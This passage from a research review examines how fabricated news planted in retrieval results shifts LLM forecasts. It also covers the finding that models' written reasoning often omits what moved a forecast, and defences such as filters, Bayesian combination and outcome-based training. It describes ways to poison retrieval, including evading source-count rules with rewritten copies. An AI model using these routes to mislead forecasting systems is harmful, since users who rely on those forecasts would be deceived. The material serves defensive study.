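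Losing the label can't fully explain why planted articles succeed. Zhang and Stadie's simple forecasters received the source and date with every passage, and they still followed false articles that carried the names of invented outlets. But the researchers didn't test the same articles under a well-known outlet's name, so we can't tell from their experiment how much weight the models gave to the source.

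Earlier work suggests that a text's relevance influences models much more than signs of reliability within it. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) asked models disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and supplied two real web passages with opposite answers. Models gave a passage's answer substantially more often after a line was added saying that the passage was about the question. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect or made the passage less persuasive. The researchers told the models to use only the text provided and left web addresses out of the prompt, so they did not test the effect of publisher labels.

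A planted article has an advantage with readers of this kind because someone wrote it specifically to address the question. Lu and Zhang's relevance filter scored planted articles 5.8 out of 6 on average, and genuine ones 3.4.

Source labels can matter in other circumstances. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or organization. They measured how the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to different sources. Overall, the models favored government agencies most and newspapers second, with named individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

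One of the 13 was Qwen2.5-7B, the model behind two of Lu and Zhang's forecasters. It gave more weight to a claim with a named source than to one without, so a general inability to use such labels can't explain why they made no difference in the forecasting experiment. In Schuster and colleagues' test, the label was the only reason to prefer one of two equally plausible claims. A news search often returns no competing claim, because newspapers don't report each day that Tether hasn't filed for bankruptcy. For an obscure publisher's name to change the forecast, the model would have to discount a report that nothing else contradicts, and neither study directly tested whether models do this.

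Repetition can also reverse the preference for institutional sources, as noted earlier, so several planted articles might outweigh one reputable report.

Both studies also found a gap between how models rate evidence and how they use it. Wan and colleagues showed models a single passage and asked how convincing it was. The ratings barely predicted whether the models would side with that passage over another. Schuster and colleagues asked their models which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model named one kind of source but had favoured the other when answering questions. In 139, it named the kind it had favoured, and its stated preference was stronger than the one its answers showed. A model's stated trust in a source is therefore informative, but it doesn't reliably predict which claims the model will adopt.

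### How much the written reasoning reveals

If a model often expresses doubt about an article without changing its forecast, its written reasons may also fail to show what does affect the forecast. When Sarfati and colleagues removed genuine articles from their forecaster's prompt one at a time, the probability changed by more than 0.05 in 460 cases. In 107 of these (23 percent), the written reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the same prompt.

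That figure may overstate the problem. The researchers averaged only three forecasts for each prompt, so some of the shifts above 0.05 could be due to chance. They also measured changes in reasoning by comparing words and characters, which could miss a small but important edit. But they also had a classifier trained on the model's internal vectors to predict whether its answer was correct. Its output moved in the same direction as the forecast in 79 percent of the 107 cases, which suggests that many of the shifts were real and that the written reasoning left out their cause.

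The model cited the articles it followed much more often when they were false. When Sarfati and colleagues added a misleading article to each of 489 questions, the model followed and cited the article on 81 percent of the questions. It mentioned the article but resisted it on 15 percent, and followed it without mentioning it on only 2.5 percent. Planted articles usually report something dramatic, which may be why the model cites them, while an ordinary article can shift a forecast slightly without supplying a reason worth stating.

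Citing an article doesn't prove that the article changed the forecast. In Zhang and Stadie's audit, 95 percent of single-search forecasts gave the invented event as their basis, but only 60 percent of the decisions differed from those made without the invented article. In many of the other cases, the model's decision already agreed with the article, and the model may have adopted a more striking reason for the same conclusion.

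Some of the reasoning may come after the decision. Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter version of their forecaster answer immediately, with an empty reasoning section. On 67 percent of the main test questions, it gave the answer it most often gave after reasoning, and its stated confidence was nearly the same. Full reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4 percent of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72 percent of the time.

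The immediate answers still drew on the retrieved articles in the prompt, so a false report could influence the model before it wrote any reasoning. The model might already favour the planted answer when it listed reasons for and against. That would help explain why Lu and Zhang's forecaster could argue both sides and still describe planted articles as "recent confirmed developments".

An explanation that cites a planted article is therefore fairly good evidence that the model used it. But an article may have influenced the forecast even if the explanation doesn't mention it, and the model may express doubt about an article without giving it less weight.

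## Can a model be made to weigh retrieved news better?

A remedy has to affect the forecast itself, because a model's response can express doubt about an article while its forecast still follows it. The model still has to use true news, such as Musk's announcement about Grok 4. Editing attention heads restored small models' recall of stored facts, but a model has no stored outcome for a future event.

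### Comparing confidence with and without the document

Wu and colleagues tried a correction that needs no retraining. The model answers each question twice, once without the document and once with it. The system then keeps the answer whose tokens the model gave the higher average probability. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 69.3 percent.

The comparison favours the document, because models give most document-based answers a very high probability, while the probabilities of unaided answers vary widely. In a second version, the researchers therefore compared percentiles. The unaided answer is chosen if it ranks higher among the model's unaided answers than the document-based answer ranks among its document-based ones. The table shows results for this version, with errors as shares of all test cases.

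| Model | Accuracy | Wrongly followed the document | Wrongly kept its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5% → 75.4% | 30.4% → 10.7% | 2.1% → 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.9% → 70.1% | 31.3% → 11.0% | 2.8% → 14.7% |
| Llama 3 | 50.0% → 64.9% | 26.4% → 11.1% | 2.1% → 18.8% |

The signal helps identify which unaided answers to restore. The correction reached 75.4 percent accuracy, while restoring unaided answers at random reached only 57.5 percent when the models wrongly kept their own answer as often as they did under the correction.

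But the test gives equal weight to cases where only the model is right and cases where only the document is right. For GPT-4o, the correction prevents about 39 errors per 100 false documents and causes about 13 per 100 true ones. It therefore reduces total errors only if false documents make up more than about a quarter of such conflicts, and the share is probably far lower in ordinary news searches.

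The correction also doesn't carry over directly to forecasts. The probability of the tokens in "0.05" measures how predictable that number was as text, not how firmly the model's knowledge supports it. Even on factual questions about the news, as noted earlier, a model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy.

One possible replacement, though not an established method, is the spread of repeated closed-book forecasts. Suppose a model's five closed-book forecasts of a government default all fall between 0.001 and 0.003, while its five forecasts of an election result range from 0.2 to 0.7. The system could require stronger evidence before abandoning the first estimate than the second.

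The spread of the forecasts would not be enough on its own. Five forecasts of 0.5 for a share price agree, but they give no reason to resist a report in either direction. The system would need to use the level of the forecasts to judge how strong the evidence must be, and the spread to judge how far to trust that level. Forecasts that agree can also be wrong, as when eight models all expected the Bank of Korea to hold its rate. So when news moves a stable forecast a long way, it might be better to search for confirmation than to discount the news automatically.

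### Telling the model to respect base rates

Lu and Zhang wrote a more cautious prompt for their Qwen forecaster. In it, they told the model that most such questions resolve NO and that coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen. They instructed it to be sceptical of speculative or single-source reports and to move far from the base rate only for "concrete, confirmed developments". They also raised the minimum relevance score from 4 to 5 and cut the maximum number of articles from ten to five.

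With clean news, these changes improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.184, as mentioned earlier, and lowered the average forecast from 0.49 to 0.39. The forecaster also ranked questions slightly better, so it doesn't seem to have become more cautious by ignoring useful news.

However, planted articles had a larger effect. With five planted articles supporting YES, the average shift beyond that caused by balanced articles rose from 0.18 to 0.22. Lu and Zhang attribute this to the stricter filter. Planted articles score higher for relevance than genuine ones, so a higher threshold removes mostly genuine news. On average, 3.7 of the remaining articles (at most five) were planted, compared with 4.1 of at most ten under the standard settings.

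The prompt may have contributed too. A fabricated report of a bankruptcy filing looks like a concrete, confirmed development, so the model could follow the instruction and still change its forecast a lot. The warning about single-source reports also helps little when five articles agree.

Another possibility is that the cautious forecaster's forecasts had further to rise. Both versions' forecasts averaged about 0.7 under attack, so the planted articles may have cancelled the added caution without making the model more credulous. This can't be the whole explanation, because articles supporting NO also had a slightly larger net effect on the cautious forecaster (0.15 instead of 0.13), even though its forecasts had less room to fall.

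Lu and Zhang changed the prompt and the filter together, so their result doesn't show that stressing base rates makes a forecaster easier to mislead. Testing the new prompt with the old filter, and the old prompt with the new filter, would settle this. The result does show that a forecaster can have a better clean Brier score without being more resistant to planted articles. In the advice experiments, prompts that made models acknowledge conflicts did not reliably make them safer either.

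### Combining the evidence with a formula

Prompting a model to consider a base rate doesn't ensure that the base rate affects its answer. In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply the base rate outside the model. For each question, they take a prior from historical data if they can, and otherwise have the model estimate one without seeing any evidence. The model then reads each piece of evidence separately and states how strongly that item supports each possible answer. A program converts these judgments into likelihoods and combines them with the prior using Bayes' rule.

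The model also identifies the origin of each item, and the program keeps only one item from each origin. The program can recalculate the forecast with any one item left out to show exactly how much that item contributed, which a model's written reasons can't reliably show.

Chen and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary one in which the same model reads the same evidence all at once. Accuracy rose for all five models. The Brier score improved for three of them, most for Grok 4.20 Fast (from 0.297 to 0.192), and was slightly worse or unchanged for the other two. Some of the questions were about facts that already existed, so the results don't measure forecasting alone.

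Tests on a smaller set of questions show which parts mattered.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 0.269 |
| Ordinary method, with the prior supplied | 0.251 |
| LEAP without the prior | 0.281 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 |
| Full LEAP | 0.206 |

The prior helped much more when a formula used it than when it was only in the prompt. This suggests that part of the problem with ordinary forecasts is how models combine evidence.

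These tests measured accuracy on collected evidence, not resistance to planted articles, and there are reasons to expect only limited protection. Suppose the prior for a bankruptcy is 5 percent, and the model takes a false report of a filing at face value, with a likelihood ratio of 100:

1/19 × 100 = 5.3, or a probability of 84 percent

The formula uses the prior correctly, but the likelihood is wrong because it leaves out the chance that someone invented the report. Under the earlier limit on likelihood ratios, this forecast should not rise above 34 percent if a planter is active one time in ten. LEAP repeats its query about an item and reduces the item's weight if the answers differ, but a vivid false report would probably get the same answer each time.

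Grouping by source would help with copies of one story. It would help less with five articles attributed to different sources, because the formula would multiply their likelihoods as if they were independent. Reading each item separately also hides the fact that no other article mentions the event, which is a useful warning sign.

As a safeguard on numerical questions with a historical record, LEAP's program drops any item of evidence whose value lies more than four standard deviations from the prior's mean. This could exclude an absurd false figure, much as GPT-4o rejected an extreme dose of olanzapine, but it could also discard an accurate report of a market crash.

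A simpler way to limit the influence of any one article is to make a separate forecast from each and take the median. When Lu and Zhang did this, including one closed-book forecast in the median, the clean Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222. A single planted article reversed 18 percent of opposing forecasts instead of 56 percent. But five planted articles still reversed 52 percent, because they could outnumber the genuine ones.

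Zhang and Stadie tested a related design that splits the archive into eight parts, makes one forecast from each and takes the median. When the false article could reach only one of the eight forecasts, it reversed 14 percent of the stock forecasts that opposed it, compared with 82 percent when it could reach all eight. But taking the median also discounts true news that appears in only one part, and the system's response to a new genuine article fell by about a third. The design also doesn't work for a forecaster that searches the open web, because there is no archive to split.

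### Keeping a written estimate

Models resisted a false sentence more often after they had stated their own answer. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that similarly states its own forecast while it searches. At points it chooses, the agent records its current probabilities, the evidence and sources behind them, what it has searched for and what it still needs to find out. The system then deletes the raw pages, and the agent continues with only the question and this record, called a belief state.

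This lowered the Brier score of a Qwen3.6 model from 0.221 to 0.193 on 126 Polymarket questions, without further training. The share of correct predictions rose only from 69.8 to 71.4 percent, a difference of two questions, so most of the improvement came from better probabilities. Market prices had a Brier score of 0.134.

A written estimate might also slow the shift towards a planted article, but much would depend on when the agent found the article. The belief state starts empty, and the agent fills it in only after it starts searching. If the false report turns up in the first search, the first recorded estimate will already reflect it. The system adds new evidence to the record without removing the old, so the false claim could influence every later step, even after the page that might have raised suspicion is gone. Recording a closed-book forecast before the first search would avoid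 part of this problem.

### Training on what happened

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains forecasting models on real outcomes. Each day the system collects about 500 questions that should resolve the next day, and the model makes four attempts at each, with at least one web search per attempt. Once the outcome is known, each attempt receives a reward equal to the negative of its squared error (the Brier score is the average of these squared errors). Training then makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. After eight days, three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) had generally improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration. They also did better on types of question they had not trained on.

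This kind of training should reduce overweighting. If a model repeatedly makes large updates after rumours of events that don't happen, it loses reward. The biology experiments support this, since the only model whose updates were about the right size was one the researchers had trained on the task.

Suspicion of false reports is harder to teach this way. In the earlier bankruptcy example, the best forecast after a report is 69 percent if nobody plants articles, and 68.3 percent if a planter supplies a fake one time in a thousand. The average penalty for using the wrong probability is the square of the difference:

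(0.690 − 0.683)² ≈ 0.00005

The reward would therefore barely distinguish a model that allows for planters from one that ignores them. It would also strongly discourage general distrust, because a model that moved only to 30 percent after such reports would lose about 0.15 each time. If the planter later became active half the time, the right forecast would be 15 percent, but the trained model would still answer 69 percent.

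Adding planted articles to the training news might solve this. The experiments with invented biographies showed that models rely less on passages when more of the passages in their training contain errors. But the model might learn only the style of those particular fakes. Outcomes are also a poor guide to whether an article was true. The false stock articles in Zhang and Stadie's study pointed in the right direction about half the time, so a reward for choosing the right direction would hardly have punished a model for following them.

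Models could also learn to look up a market price, which Han and colleagues allow. That would improve forecasts and might limit the effect of a false article, but it would not teach them to judge news.

An alternative is to reward the reasoning. Chai and colleagues examined 150 forecasting runs and found that runs with reasoning errors reached the right outcome about as often as runs without them. They therefore had another model grade each stage of the research without access to the outcome. The grades cover the reliability of sources, the handling of unverified or repeated reports, and whether each change in probability fits the evidence. Fabricated facts and other serious faults result in the lowest reward. After supervised training and then training on these grades, their best model scored 0.147 on the 126 questions.

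This reward can favour caution about a report even if the event later happens. But the grader can't check recent events any better than the forecaster can. It also judges the written reasoning, which may not show what influenced the forecast, so a model could learn to express doubt without adjusting its forecast. Requiring probabilities to fit the evidence gives some protection against this if the grader applies the requirement well.

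### Removing what the model distrusts

The most direct way to keep a model from relying on passages it judges false is to remove them before it forecasts. Zhang and Stadie tested this on stock questions. The forecasting model judged each of five retrieved passages separately, the system deleted any the model labeled fabricated, and the model then forecast from the rest.

The filter removed 99.7 percent of the false articles and cut the reversal rate from 74 to 23 percent, close to the 17 to 20 percent of opposing forecasts that reverse even when the model sees no false article. But it also removed 34 percent of genuine passages and 47 percent of the new genuine articles that the researchers added as a test.

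On days without an attack, the filter changed 27 percent of decisions. A second run without the filter changed 18 percent, so the filter seems to account for about 9 percentage points. Of the clean forecasts large enough for a user to act on, only 37 percent were still that large and in the same direction after filtering, which suggests that the filter often replaced a definite forecast with a weak one. Accuracy did not measurably fall, but it was close to chance even without the filter, so this test could easily have missed harm from the lost news.

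The filter also failed against genuine articles with one fact changed. Zhang and Stadie altered 46 articles this way so that each supported the planter's side. The filter removed 35 percent of them, about the same share as it removed of ordinary genuine passages. The altered articles reversed 32 percent of opposing forecasts both with and without the filter. The filter still forces a planter to use a weaker article, since wholly invented ones reversed 74 percent of opposing forecasts without it.

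Deletion treats an uncertain verdict as certain. If one article in ten is false, a passage that these models call fabricated still has about an 81 percent chance of being genuine. Suppose the passage is the bankruptcy report, which justifies a forecast of 69 percent if it is genuine and 10 percent if someone invented it without knowing the outcome. The forecast should then be:

0.81 × 0.69 + 0.19 × 0.10 = 0.58

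Deleting the report would return the forecast to 10 percent. If half of all such articles were false, the same calculation would give 29 percent. Giving a suspicious report less weight therefore keeps some of its information, but it requires estimating how common false reports are.

Zhang and Stadie suggest, but have not tested, another rule, which is to discount any event that rests on a single source. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor already detects this weakness in some runs. The rule would have to count rewritten copies as one source, or someone planting a story could get around it by publishing several versions. It would also delay the system's response to a true exclusive until another newsroom had independently confirmed it.
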